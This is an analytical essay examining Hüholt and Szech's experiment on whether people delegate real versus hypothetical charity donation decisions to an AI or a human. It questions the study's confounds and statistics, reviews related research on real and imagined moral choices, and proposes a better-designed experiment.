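Participants also rated how much responsibility they wanted, how responsible they felt for the outcome, and how morally obliged they felt to decide. Hüholt's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), which includes the same experiment, reports the average of the three ratings for each group. Among people who could delegate to a human, those who kept the decision averaged 3.97 out of 5 and those who delegated it averaged 3.21. Among people who could delegate to an AI, the averages were 4.13 and 3.13.

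People who delegated thus reported less responsibility than those who kept the decision, by 0.76 points when the delegate was human and 1.00 when it was an AI. Hüholt and Szech take the extra 0.24 points as a sign that an AI is better at relieving people of responsibility. Yet the people who delegated gave similar ratings, 3.21 with a human delegate and 3.13 with an AI. Two-thirds of the extra drop comes from the people who kept the decision, who reported more responsibility when the alternative was an AI. Perhaps turning down an AI made them feel more strongly that the choice was theirs. Or perhaps people who cared less about responsibility delegated to the AI when they would otherwise have decided for themselves, so those who still kept the decision were more conscientious on average.

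The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating makes people feel less responsible or whether people who feel less responsible are more likely to delegate. One of the three ratings makes the second possibility likely, because someone who doesn't want to be responsible for a decision has an obvious motive to delegate it.

### From responsibility to belief

Hüholt and Szech combine these results into an explanation that runs in five steps.

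1. Deciding for others is a burden. It brings responsibility and possible regret, and delegating offers relief.
2. The burden is heavier when the consequences are real, so the wish to escape it is stronger.
3. Delegating to another person is hard to excuse. Moral judgement is subjective, so a stranger has no better claim to decide than the participant, who may feel that "if a human decides, it should be me".
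4. An AI is a different kind of decision-maker, and its uncertain moral capability leaves wiggle room.
5. People who want to escape the choice use that room to raise their opinion of the AI, which makes delegating look sensible.

If this is right, people's opinions of AI should improve only when they bear a heavy responsibility and can hand it to an AI. The capability ratings fit that prediction, which was one of the researchers' hypotheses.

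Other parts of the explanation have less support. The researchers assume that real consequences made participants feel more responsible, but they report the responsibility ratings only by delegate and by whether people delegated, not by whether the consequences were real. Their account of why delegating to a human is hard to excuse is plausible, but they offered it after finding an effect they had not predicted. The relief of not having to decide applies equally to both delegates, as they point out, so it can't explain why people preferred the AI.

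The reasons that delegators ticked from a list in Study 2 are also difficult to interpret. As in Study 1, people who delegated to AI chose "better decision" more often than those who delegated to a human. But delegators facing a hypothetical choice were more likely than those facing a real one to say they wanted to hand over responsibility. At face value, this contradicts the idea that responsibility weighs more when the consequences are real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people admit to this motive more readily when nothing is at stake. That may well be true, but it lets the theory fit either result, since more mentions of responsibility in the real condition would also have counted in its favour.

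Hüholt and Szech consider the simpler possibility that the spread of tools like ChatGPT has led people to trust an AI's moral choices more than an average person's. This could explain why people prefer an AI delegate to a human one, but not why their opinion of AI depends on whether the donation is real, since trust based only on experience with such tools should be the same in both conditions. They prefer belief adaptation as the explanation for this effect, although other differences between the conditions could also have produced it.

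If people do keep a convenient view of AI, they might also avoid information that could contradict it. Hüholt describes two further experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision in either a trolley-type dilemma or a similar case involving only property damage. They could then read an explanation at no cost. Most wanted to read it, and on average they were about as likely to want it in the moral case as in the property case. People who were more motivated to defend their existing views were less likely to ask for the explanation. These results give little support to the idea that people generally avoid learning how an AI makes moral decisions. But these participants had not delegated a decision, so they had less to excuse than someone who had just done so.

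Many rules for AI require a "human in the loop", a person who checks the machine's decisions and can overrule them. Based on their explanation, Hüholt and Szech warn that this person is a weak safeguard if thinking well of the machine also lets them avoid responsibility.

### A snapshot from 2024

The researchers name three main limits. They kept the design deliberately simple, so they can't say how people would react to an AI that came with an explanation or seemed more human. They did not test ways of keeping responsibility with the delegator, such as tracing the outcome back to that person. They also describe their findings as a snapshot of people's relationship with AI, which may change as people get used to it. Only longer-term studies could track that change.

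The journal received the manuscript on 16 December 2024, so the main data most likely date from that year or earlier. The later check may be more recent, because the researchers revised the paper until December 2025. AI systems have since become far more capable and more familiar. Hüholt cites OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and notes that people increasingly use such systems for companionship and emotional support. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), people now bring chatbots ethical dilemmas that they might once have left to a friend or their own conscience.

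In spring 2025, a team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, raised money for the vitamin A programme of Helen Keller International, one of the charities in the experiment. Agent Village's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, a donation page for a second charity, describes the campaign as led by AI. On the campaign's final day, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, an appeal for donations, put the total for Helen Keller International at $1,481 from 17 supporters. These agents argued for a charity in public, whereas the network in the experiment chose between two without comment.

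Someone who reads the words "an artificial intelligence" today may therefore picture a chatbot they use every week. This could change the results in either direction. Familiarity might raise people's opinion of AI and lead more of them to delegate. It might also make their opinions firmer, so that they adjust them less when they face a hard choice. The capability ratings describe what people thought around 2024.

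Most research on delegating to AI measures intentions, willingness or self-reported use, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out, and not what people do when a decision has consequences. Hüholt and Szech, by contrast, observed thousands of people who either handed over a real decision or kept it. But those who delegated relied on the AI unusually completely, because they never saw what it chose. People who ask a chatbot about a moral problem usually read its answer and can reject it, so the share who delegated does not show how many people would follow an AI's moral advice after reading it.

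## Why the imagined choice is a poor comparison

Hüholt and Szech attribute the difference between their two conditions to the burden of making a real decision. This is not a safe inference, because the conditions differed in more than whether the researchers paid out the donation. In the hypothetical-consequence condition, participants also did not have to choose a charity, faced no time limit and did not read how large the donation would be. The researchers published their full instructions, so readers can consider whether each of these differences could have produced the results.

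### What else changed

Participants in Study 2 first read whether their decisions would have real consequences. Both versions of this page asked them to decide carefully. They then read the same facts about the two charities, covering malaria, vitamin A deficiency and costs, but the sentences introducing those facts differed between the versions. Hüholt and Szech's statement that everyone received identical information about the charities is therefore true only of the facts.

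When the consequences were real, participants read that the researchers would give $5 to the malaria charity in their name, which could save one child. They could intervene and give $7 to the vitamin A charity, which would reach seven children. When the consequences were hypothetical, participants read only that donations to the malaria charity protect children, although the vitamin A page still mentioned seven children. This made it much harder to see the trade-off between one child and seven that makes the task resemble a trolley problem. Participants would have had to work it out from the prices, about $5 for a net and $1 for a child's vitamin A.

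The decision itself also worked differently.

| Feature | Real consequences | Hypothetical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The donation | $5 or $7, in the participant's name | No sum and no mention of the participant's name |
| If the participant does nothing | The malaria charity gets the money | The instructions don't say |
| After declining to delegate | Choose a charity within 20 seconds | Nothing more to decide |
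| How to answer | Click a button to delegate, or "Next" to decide oneself | Tick one of two options, shown in random order |
| Later questions about the decision | What participants did and felt | What they would do and feel |

Some of these differences are hard to avoid, since a question about an imagined choice has to ask what people would do. Others could have been avoided, because people can easily imagine a $5 donation and can choose between two charities under a time limit without any money changing hands. The researchers deliberately left out the choice of charity so that participants would be certain their answers had no real-world effect. As a result, these participants predicted how they would handle a decision they would never face, instead of making an imaginary version of the same decision.

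Experimenters can make such comparisons cleaner. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, an experiment on sharing money, replaces ChatGPT with a simple computer program in the control condition and keeps the steps of the decision the same.

### Differences that affect both delegates alike

The interaction combines a 3.8-point rise in delegation to AI with a 4.7-point fall in delegation to humans. Within each condition, people offered an AI and people offered a human read the same instructions, apart from the delegate's name and description. Any accidental difference between the conditions therefore affected both groups, and could distort the interaction only if it changed delegation to AI and to humans by different amounts.

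When the consequences were real, people could delegate to avoid having to choose a charity within a time limit, whereas in the hypothetical case those who kept the decision had nothing more to do. People facing a real donation therefore had an extra reason to delegate that need not involve moral responsibility, since they might simply have wanted to finish the survey.

If this reason added 4 points to delegation in both groups, the payout itself would have lowered delegation to AI by 0.2 points and delegation to humans by 8.7. The interaction would be the same size, but real stakes would not have made people hand more decisions to AI.

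The response format could have had the opposite effect. In the real-consequence condition, participants kept the decision by clicking "Next", the button people click on page after page of a survey, so someone who wasn't reading would have kept it. In the hypothetical condition, someone who ticked an option without reading had an even chance of choosing to delegate. If 8 percent of participants in each condition answered this carelessly, that alone would make delegation 4 percentage points higher in the hypothetical condition, whether the delegate was a human or an AI. This would explain most of the unexpected fall in delegation to humans, and would mean that real stakes raised delegation to AI by nearly 8 points instead of 3.8. The true share was probably smaller, because the researchers disqualified people who repeatedly failed the comprehension questions.

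These 4-point effects are invented, and the study cannot measure the real ones. They show that the interaction is less vulnerable to bias than either of the two changes it compares. An experimenter who wanted to know whether real stakes raise delegation to AI, without comparing it with delegation to humans, would also have to remove the differences that affect both groups equally.

An accidental difference could also affect both groups in the same direction but by unequal amounts. If more people were close to delegating when the delegate was an AI, wanting to avoid the donation screen would have led more of them to delegate. This might explain the rise in delegation to AI, but it could not explain the fall in delegation to humans, because avoiding a chore gives people no reason to delegate less.

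### Differences that could favour the AI

Other differences may well have affected the two groups unequally, and the countdown is one of the more worrying. Participants facing real consequences knew they would have 20 seconds to act, while those in the hypothetical condition read nothing about a time limit. Those who knew about the limit could work out that another participant had been under the same pressure. A stranger who chose in a hurry or let the time run out is a poor delegate, whereas 20 seconds is plenty of time for a computer. The countdown could therefore have made people less willing to delegate to a human and more willing to delegate to an AI, which is the pattern the researchers found.

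The clearer numbers could also have helped the AI. Myers and Everett found that people expect an AI to give utilitarian advice. A choice between helping one child and helping seven looks partly like a calculation, so people may think it suits a machine. Without a number on the malaria page, the same choice seems to depend more on which cause someone cares about.

Giving the money in the participant's name might have discouraged delegation to a human in particular. People may not mind letting a tool choose a gift made in their name, yet dislike letting a stranger choose it. This difference is harder to call a flaw, because a sense of ownership may be part of what makes a donation feel real.

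Finally, people who predict their own behaviour may describe how they would like to behave. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human. Someone who senses this disapproval might be reluctant to say they would use an AI but still use one when the choice is real. However, even in the hypothetical condition, participants were 5 points more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human, so they can't have found the idea very embarrassing.

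There is no direct evidence for any of these possibilities. The other two samples don't provide any, because everyone in Study 1 and in the later check faced real consequences. The comparison between real and imagined choices therefore depends entirely on Study 2. A hypothetical condition with the same countdown, sums and donation screen would have removed most of the doubt.

### How large the change is

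In her dissertation, Hüholt repeats the claim that delegation to AI was 40 percent less likely when consequences were hypothetical. The claim rests on the interaction's odds ratio of 0.60, which measures the change for AI relative to the change for humans. For AI alone, the odds of delegation were 17 percent lower.

An odds ratio of 0.60 isn't enough to tell how people's use of AI changed, because it would also result if delegation to AI had stayed the same and the odds of delegating to a human had risen by two-thirds. The share of people who delegated to AI was 13 percent smaller in the hypothetical condition.

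The rise in delegation to AI is also uncertain. With roughly 1,200 people in each of the four groups, the 95 percent interval around the 3.8-point rise runs from about 0.2 to 7.4 points, so the true rise could plausibly be close to zero. The interval for the fall in delegation to humans runs from about 1.7 to 7.8 points, and the interval for the interaction from about 4 to 13. The data therefore strongly suggest that the conditions affected the two kinds of delegation differently, but are much weaker evidence that real stakes increased delegation to AI.

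### Other reasons for the higher ratings

The capability ratings are a separate matter because they measure what people believed, not whom they chose. Among people offered an AI, the average rating rose from 2.63 to 2.81, which Hüholt and Szech attribute to belief adaptation. At least three other explanations would fit the same averages.

First, putting an AI in charge of real donations suggests that it works. Participants in the real-consequence condition learned from a research university that an AI could determine which charity received money to protect children. They could reasonably conclude that the researchers would not have used a bad system. In the hypothetical condition, no AI was in use, so participants had no such evidence of its quality. The network only imitated other participants, so people who reasoned this way overestimated how much the researchers had vetted its moral judgement,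 but they were not deceiving themselves.

Real stakes may also make people think harder. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI with real money might consider that it doesn't get tired, has no favourite charity and can compare costs, while someone answering an imaginary question might go with a first impression, which for many people is that machines should not make moral decisions. This explanation is incomplete, because harder thinking could just as easily bring objections to mind. The researchers had completion times, since they excluded people who finished too quickly, but they do not report whether people took longer when the donation was real.

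Alternatively, the choice may have influenced the ratings. All participants rated AI after deciding whether to delegate, and people like their answers to be consistent. A person who delegated to the AI just to save time might later agree that AI makes good decisions, because disagreeing would make the choice look careless. This pressure may be stronger when the delegation is real than when it is imagined.

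This last explanation is close to belief adaptation, since both make the rating self-serving, but they differ in whether the belief influences the decision. If people think better of the AI in order to delegate, correcting their opinion might lead fewer of them to delegate. If they adjust their answers only afterwards, the correction would change their ratings but not whether they delegate.

Hüholt and Szech argue against two sceptical explanations for the higher ratings. People were randomly assigned to conditions, so an unusual number of AI enthusiasts could have ended up in one condition only by luck. Ratings stayed at 2.47 among people with a human delegate, so real consequences don't simply make everyone rate AI higher.

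Two of the three statements were about an AI in a situation like the one in the study, and the situations differed, but this difference is unlikely to explain the rise by itself. People with a human delegate read about the same countdown, and their ratings did not change. If the countdown had made people think that an AI would choose better than they could, those ratings should have risen too.

The reply doesn't rule out the three rivals, however, because each of them also needs an AI on offer.

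| Explanation | Why ratings don't rise with a human delegate | Whose ratings should rise when an AI is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief adaptation | People can't use the AI as an excuse | Mainly people who delegate |
| Real use as a sign of quality | No AI is in use | People who delegate and people who don't |
| Harder thinking | People have no AI to think about | People who delegate and people who don't |
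| Fitting ratings to the choice | Nobody has chosen for or against an AI | People who delegate, while others' ratings may fall |

The researchers also argue that genuine perceptions of capability "should remain stable regardless of decision impact". That would follow if people learned nothing new about the AI from the real-consequence condition. But seeing an AI trusted with real donations may give them relevant information, and a genuine opinion should change in response to that.

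Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if similar people drop out of each. Hüholt and Szech removed participants who repeatedly failed the comprehension questions, but they don't report how many they lost from each condition. The published figures therefore can't rule out that AI sceptics dropped out more often when an AI was about to decide a real donation, though there is no particular reason to think they did.

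In the hypothetical condition, where no money was involved, people offered an AI rated AI 0.16 points higher than people offered a human (2.63 against 2.47). Real consequences widened the gap by another 0.18 points. Nearly half of the total difference therefore appeared when people had little responsibility to escape. This is consistent with belief adaptation, because Hüholt and Szech describe the incentive to adapt beliefs as weaker in hypothetical decisions, not absent. But the same pattern could arise if people take the offer of an AI as a sign that it is suitable, and as a stronger sign when the donation is real.

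### How much the extra delegators explain

Some of the rise in ratings must come from the additional people who delegated. In the researchers' regression, people who delegated to the AI rated it about 1.08 points higher than those who could have delegated but did not (3.50 against 2.42). Real consequences added 3.8 delegators per hundred people, so the extra delegators account for about 0.04 points (0.038 × 1.08) of the 0.18-point rise, or less than a quarter.

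This holds whether delegating raised people's opinions or those who already had higher opinions were more likely to delegate. The other 0.14 points must come from higher ratings among people who would have made the same choice in either condition.

The published averages fit different accounts of who rated the AI higher when the donation was real. Everyone offered an AI might have rated it about 0.14 points higher, or only delegators might have rated it higher. If people who kept the decision averaged 2.42 in both conditions, while delegators averaged about 3.25 with an imaginary donation and 3.72 with a real one, the overall averages would also be 2.63 and 2.81. Belief adaptation fits the second account better, because people who kept the decision had no delegation to excuse.

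Hüholt and Szech report ratings by condition and by whether people delegated, but not by both together. They avoided a test based on delegators because these people selected themselves, which is a good reason not to make it the main test. But the ratings of people who kept the decision would still be informative. If real stakes led the AI's warmer supporters to delegate, the remaining people should on average think slightly worse of AI. A rise in their ratings would be hard to explain as an excuse for delegating, and would favour the idea that people took real use as a sign of quality or thought harder about the AI. The researchers published their data with the article, so others can check.

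Some of the 1.08-point difference may not come from having used the AI. In the same regression, among people who could delegate only to a human, those who did so rated AI about 0.35 points higher than those who decided for themselves, although they had no AI delegation to justify. Perhaps people who delegate are less sure of their own judgement and so readier to agree that an AI could do better. If the same is true of people who delegated to the AI, about a third of the difference is unrelated to having used it.

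### The statement closest to the decision

If people raise their opinion of AI to justify delegating a decision, the change should be clearest in their responses to the statement that an AI could make that decision better than they could. Hüholt gives the average for each statement, but combines both kinds of delegate.

| Statement, in short | Real | Hypothetical | Rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
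| An AI can choose better than I can here | 2.57 | 2.52 | 0.05 | 0.072 |
| I fully trust an AI to choose well in a case like this | 2.83 | 2.73 | 0.10 | 0.0029 |
| AI can make good moral decisions | 2.52 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |

The rise was smallest for the statement closest to the decision, and it was the only rise that missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.072). The evidence for it may be even weaker. For people with a human delegate, the researchers report two p-values for the comparison of overall ratings, 0.42 from one method and 0.84 from another. Because 0.84 is exactly double 0.42, the smaller value probably comes from a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. If the 0.072 also comes from a one-sided test, the ordinary two-sided value would be about 0.14.

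However, combining the groups makes the rises look smaller than they were among people offered an AI delegate. Average ratings did not change among people with a human delegate. If this was true of each statement separately, the rises among people with an AI delegate were about twice as large, or roughly 0.10, 0.20 and 0.24. The comparison with oneself might then pass the threshold in the AI group, though its rise would still be the smallest of the three.

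The pattern across statements can't count as evidence for belief adaptation if the theory allows the largest change to be in either the specific statement or the general one. Defenders of the theory could plausibly explain a larger change in the general statement by saying that agreeing that AI can make good moral decisions justifies delegating almost as well as admitting that an AI chooses better than oneself, and without hurting one's pride. The pattern doesn't favour the idea that people treat real use as a sign of quality either, because learning that researchers trusted an AI with these donations should mainly affect opinions about AI in such cases.

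The reasons that delegators ticked provide another test. If real stakes prompt people to inflate the AI's abilities, they should especially increase the number who say they delegated because the AI would decide better. In a note to their results, Hüholt and Szech write that people give this reason more for AI, especially when consequences are real. But in their estimates, the odds that a delegator ticked "better decision" were about 1.7 times as high for AI as for a human when the donation was real, and about 2.2 times as high when it was imaginary. The difference between these ratios could easily be due to chance, so the data don't support the claim that the gap is larger when consequences are real.

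The researchers have better evidence for another part of their explanation, that people who find a real choice hard are drawn to AI. When the donation was real, people who delegated to AI had about 1.7 times the odds of saying that the decision was too difficult or that they had no clear preference, compared with people who delegated to a human. When it was imaginary, the odds were about 0.8 times as high. A reversal this large would seldom occur by chance. But these figures describe only people who delegated, so they could reflect who chose to delegate and not how the stakes affected anyone's reasons.

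### Whether the participants trusted AI too much

The study didn't measure how well the AI chose, so we can't conclude that people overtrusted it, even if belief adaptation is correct and they did think better of AI because it was convenient.

The average rating was below the scale's midpoint in every condition, although the average among people who delegated to the AI was above it. The midpoint marks only where disagreement turns into agreement, so the rating an AI deserves could be higher or lower than any of these averages.

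Measuring how much trust the AI deserved would require deciding what makes one choice between nets and vitamins better than the other. If the standard is agreement with other people, the network could have had a modest advantage over the human delegate. In the United States, 64.6 percent of those who decided for themselves left the money with the malaria charity. A network that learned to pick this option every time would agree with a randomly drawn American participant in about 65 of 100 cases, while two randomly drawn participants would agree with each other in only about 54 (0.646² + 0.354² ≈ 0.54). By this standard, people who expected the AI to choose better than a stranger would have been right, although its advantage would come only from always siding with the majority.

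Another possible standard is the number of lives saved per dollar. Some students in Study 1 noted that, by the available estimates, saving a life cost less with vitamin A than with mosquito nets. If they were right, and if this is the standard that matters, most of the Americans made the worse choice. A network trained to imitate their choices would do the same, because it has no way to correct a mistake that most of them share.

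A decision could also be better because it fits the values of the person who delegated it, and the network may have matched those values more often than a stranger would. But people who wanted a decision that reflected their own values could have made it themselves.

Participants couldn't take any of this into account, because they didn't know how the network worked. The statements they rated were about "an AI" or AI in general, so someone could correctly believe that a well-designed AI can choose between charities and still be wrong to expect a good choice from this one. Scoring the network would therefore not be enough to show whether the ratings were accurate. The researchers would also have had to ask what participants expected of this system, for example how often it would choose the charity that saves more lives.

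Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the higher ratings in the real-consequence condition were more or less accurate. If the kind of AI participants had in mind deserved a 2 on this scale, those with a real donation were more mistaken than those with an imaginary one. They were less mistaken if it deserved a 4, even if they thought well of it only because they wanted to avoid the choice.

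## How experiments make moral choices real

Psychologists and economists were comparing real and imagined moral choices long before researchers offered participants an AI to choose for them. The two kinds of choice differ greatly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and the direction of the difference varies. These researchers have also developed methods that would test Hüholt and Szech's explanation more fairly.

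### Where real and imagined choices differ

One of the largest gaps between what people said they would do and what they did appeared when they could make money by letting someone else suffer. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another volunteer would receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent it. At the end, a random draw would multiply whatever they had left by up to ten. Participants met the volunteer beforehand, felt a mild sample shock and watched the volunteer's hand react on video. The volunteer was in fact working for the researchers, who had recorded the videos in advance. These participants kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people only read about the situation and said what they would do, and their answers would have left them with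 £1.53 on average.

FeldmanHall and colleagues described the task to 88 other people, and 74 percent predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, which also compares real and imagined dilemmas, suggests that people misjudge how they will act because they imagine a dilemma in a calm, "cold" state, while the real situation provokes a "hot" one.

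However, the two versions differed in more than their consequences. Participants in the real version made 20 separate decisions with money in hand and a person on screen, while the others answered a single question about a short text. In a second study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, the more detail people received about the imagined situation, the closer their answers came to what people did in the real one. Part of the £11 gap therefore came from how little the text described.

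People with nothing to gain can also choose differently when the choice is real. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Only 16 percent let the shock go to the five, while 34 percent of the 83 students who read a description of the same dilemma said they would. Facing real mice made people more willing to harm one animal to spare five, so real choices are not simply more selfish than imagined ones.

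All the students had also rated ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice, but did not reliably predict what they did about real ones. Bostyn et al. conclude that research on hypothetical dilemmas does little to predict behaviour. In a commentary, Bialek (2019) rejects the idea that such dilemmas reveal little about real moral choices. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, reply that their real-life study had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting a link between ratings and choices as strong as the one in the hypothetical version.

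The published figures are less decisive than that reply suggests. Each extra point of support for sacrificing one to save several, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one. The 95 percent interval around the second figure runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the real link could be as strong as the imagined one. Timing may also have strengthened the link in the imagined version, because those students read about the mice straight after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others met the mice a week or two later. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable it made them, so the imagined dilemmas captured something about the real experience.

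Real and imagined choices can also look the same on average. In a dictator game, one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had 1,195 people in the UK divide £1 under three payment schemes, and later had another 308 people divide £5.

| Sum to divide | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
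|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | about 42% given | about 42% given | about 42% given |
| £5 | £1.57 given (31%) | £2.12 given (42%) | £2.05 given (41%) |

With £1 at stake, real payment did not change the average amount people gave, but people dividing imaginary money more often chose an equal split and less often gave everything away. With £5 at stake, people gave less when they were certain to be paid, but with a one-in-ten chance of payment they gave about as much as with no payment. The most likely explanation is that £1, or a one-in-ten chance of £5, is too little to make people think about what they are giving up. The two experiments were four years apart and the second sample was older, so the size of the stake may not be the only reason their results differ.

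### Changing only the probability

Participants and researchers don't always agree on which consequences are real. The students who faced real mice were on average 55 percent sure that no shock would come. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that participants can also suspect that hypothetical payments are real. They asked another 299 participants how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Those who had read that payments were "hypothetical" put the chance at 30 percent on average, and fewer than a third of them expected no payment at all. The average estimate dropped to 10 percent only when the instructions stated that the money was not real.

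Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, make a choice more or less real by varying the probability that it is carried out. Everyone faces the same task, reads the same instructions and makes a binding choice. Participants know the probability in advance, and if their choice isn't carried out, the researchers do something fixed that participants can't influence. Only the probability differs between groups, so differences in wording, layout or effort can't explain a difference in behaviour.

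How people respond to a lower probability that researchers will carry out their choice depends on their motives. Someone who cares only about consequences should choose as if the researchers will carry it out, because her choice makes no difference if they don't. Lowering the probability reduces the expected benefit and the expected cost of giving by the same proportion, so it should not change what she chooses.

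Someone who puts duty before everything else should not change his choice either. If he thinks he must give half, he must give half whether or not the money will ever arrive. Immanuel Kant took this view of lying, holding that you must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding.

Only people who weigh duty against consequences should choose differently when their choice is less likely to be carried out. Suppose someone has £10 and gets one point for each pound she keeps, but only if the researchers carry out her choice. She also gets 2√d points from choosing to give d pounds, whether or not the choice is carried out. If π is the probability that it is carried out, she picks the d that maximises π(10 − d) + 2√d, ignoring whatever she gets otherwise because she can't influence it. The best choice is d = 1/π². She gives £1 if her choice is certain to be carried out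 and £4 if the chance is one in two, because each pound she gives then costs her only 50p on average, while choosing to give feels just as good.

Chen and Schonger tested this in Zurich, where participants wrote down how much of a sum, usually 20 Swiss francs, they would give to Doctors Without Borders, and sealed the answer in an envelope. Each participant knew the chance that the researchers would open their envelope, which was either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16, and that they would otherwise shred it unread. In the 71 opened envelopes, people had given 25 percent when the chance was high and 38 percent when it was low. The difference was statistically significant in one test and narrowly missed significance in another. An online version, in which 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross, gave clearer evidence. People gave 18 percent when their choice was certain to count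 and 27 percent when it had a 1 in 100 chance of counting.

Duty isn't the only possible explanation. People might have wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, and given more to make up for the lower probability that their choice would count. To test this, Chen and Schonger varied what happened to the money when a choice did not count. When the whole sum went to charity in that case, people with a target amount should have given less as the probability fell, but participants still gave more. People might also have thought less carefully about a choice that would probably not count, but in the laboratory they spent about as long deciding at both probabilities.

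Experimenters often save money by paying out only some of the choices, as Hüholt and Szech did for one participant in ten. Chen and Schonger warn that this can make people look more generous than they would be if every choice counted, and results from the £5 dictator game suggest the same. Hüholt and Szech's real-consequence condition may therefore not have felt fully real, and paying out every choice might have produced a larger effect. But their participants had none of their own money at stake, so their study is only loosely comparable to the other experiments.

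Varying the probability π that the researchers carry out a decision would also help to explain why people delegate. Suppose a woman can hand a donation decision to an AI. If the researchers carry out the decision, delegating spares her a burden of responsibility worth 6 points, but she expects to lose 4 points because the AI would choose worse than she would. She also loses 1 point from feeling that she has shirked a duty, whether or not they carry it out. Delegating is worth 2π − 1 points to her, so she does it only if π is above one half. Without the feeling of shirking, it would be worth 2π points, and she would delegate at any probability above zero.

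This example shows a gap in Hüholt and Szech's explanation. They argue that people delegate more when consequences are real because the burden of responsibility is heavier. But the harm people fear from a bad choice also becomes more likely, and the burden and the expected harm may grow in proportion. In that case, delegation rises only if something unrelated to the outcome was discouraging it, such as a reluctance to shirk, or if people's beliefs change. The woman might persuade herself that the AI is nearly as good as she is, which would shrink the expected loss from 4 points to 1. Counting delegations can't separate these possibilities, so an experimenter must also measure people's beliefs.

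### Paying for accurate beliefs

People lose nothing by overstating their agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. Economists often address this by paying participants more when their stated beliefs turn out to be accurate, so that participants have a reason not to state a belief just because it is convenient.

The binarized scoring rule is a widely used method for getting participants to report their beliefs honestly. A participant states how likely a claim is to be true, and her answer affects her chance of winning a fixed prize. If r is the stated probability, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false. Someone who believes the claim is 70 percent likely to be true has a 79 percent chance of winning if she reports 70 percent, compared with 75 percent if she reports 50 percent and 70 percent if she reports certainty. She does best by reporting what she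 believes, and because the prize is fixed, this holds whether or not she likes taking risks.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested how well such rules work outside the laboratory. They randomly assigned 470 online participants to the binarized rule, a second rule that rewards honesty, or a flat fee. When participants estimated known probabilities, such as those of dice rolls, the three groups were equally accurate on average, although less educated participants did better under the two rules than with the flat fee. Participants also judged whether factual statements were true and how well other people would know the answers. Those paid the flat fee were most likely to answer exactly 50 percent, and those under the binarized rule were least likely.

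The rules thus seem to work mainly by getting people to think instead of giving a lazy answer. They also take longer to explain and are harder to understand. It is less clear from this experiment whether they restrain wishful thinking, because people have little reason to hope that a die shows a particular number. Someone who wants to avoid a hard decision, however, has a reason to hope that an AI is good at making it.

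Researchers can pay participants for accuracy only if they can check the answer, and nobody can check the claim that "AI can make good moral decisions". Researchers could instead have an AI make 100 donation choices and ask a specified panel, such as 25 professional charity evaluators, which option they prefer in each. Participants would then estimate how likely it is that the AI agreed with the panel's majority in a case drawn at random from the 100. If it agreed in 72, the correct answer is 72 percent. This question measures beliefs about the AI's agreement with that panel, not about moral truth.

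Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI already pay for performance, though usually not for accurate beliefs about the AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 studies with online workers from the literature up to November 2023. Of these, 52 paid bonuses, mostly for performance, such as 5 cents for each review that a worker labelled correctly. Only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results, only five discussed how the researchers explained it to participants, and eight did not mention payment.

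These bonuses give participants a reason to use an AI well, but they put only the participant's own money at stake. They therefore can't make a moral choice real in Hüholt and Szech's sense, where someone else bears the consequences. It is also unclear whether the bonuses change trust. Kaur and colleagues describe one study in which larger rewards affected how much people over-relied on an AI, and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on trust in a model.

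### An improved donation experiment

A version of the donation experiment that combined these methods would avoid the accidental differences between Hüholt and Szech's conditions. It could run as follows.

1. The researchers collect 100 choices between two charities. A named panel picks a charity in each case, and so do several AI systems and a group of ordinary participants. This gives every AI system a score for agreement with the panel, along with a score for the average participant.
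2. They pick one of the AI systems by lot and tell all later participants that they did so. Nobody can then take its use as a sign that the researchers thought highly of it.
3. Each new participant reads about one of the 100 choices and can either make it or delegate it. Chance decides whether the delegate is the AI or an earlier participant who has already chosen.
4. The instructions state that the researchers will carry out the decision with a probability of either 5 or 95 percent, and will otherwise donate nothing. Everything else is identical, and nobody faces a countdown.
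5. Participants estimate how often the AI and the average earlier participant agree with the panel, with the same bonus for accuracy in every group. Half of them, chosen at random, do this just before deciding whether to delegate, and the other half just after.

Participants who answer before deciding must already know the probability and who the delegate is, since otherwise they would have no reason to adjust their beliefs. Asking first could affect the decision by drawing attention to the AI's quality, and randomizing the order of the question and the decision would show whether it does.

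If participants who could delegate to the AI thought better of it at 95 percent than at 5 percent, even when they answered before deciding, and participants with a human delegate did not, this would be much stronger evidence for belief adaptation than the existing ratings. It would be stronger because people would be giving up money to hold the belief. If the difference appeared only among those who answered after deciding, they would more likely be justifying a choice already made. Comparing the estimates with the AI's score would also show whether real stakes had made people's beliefs more or less accurate.

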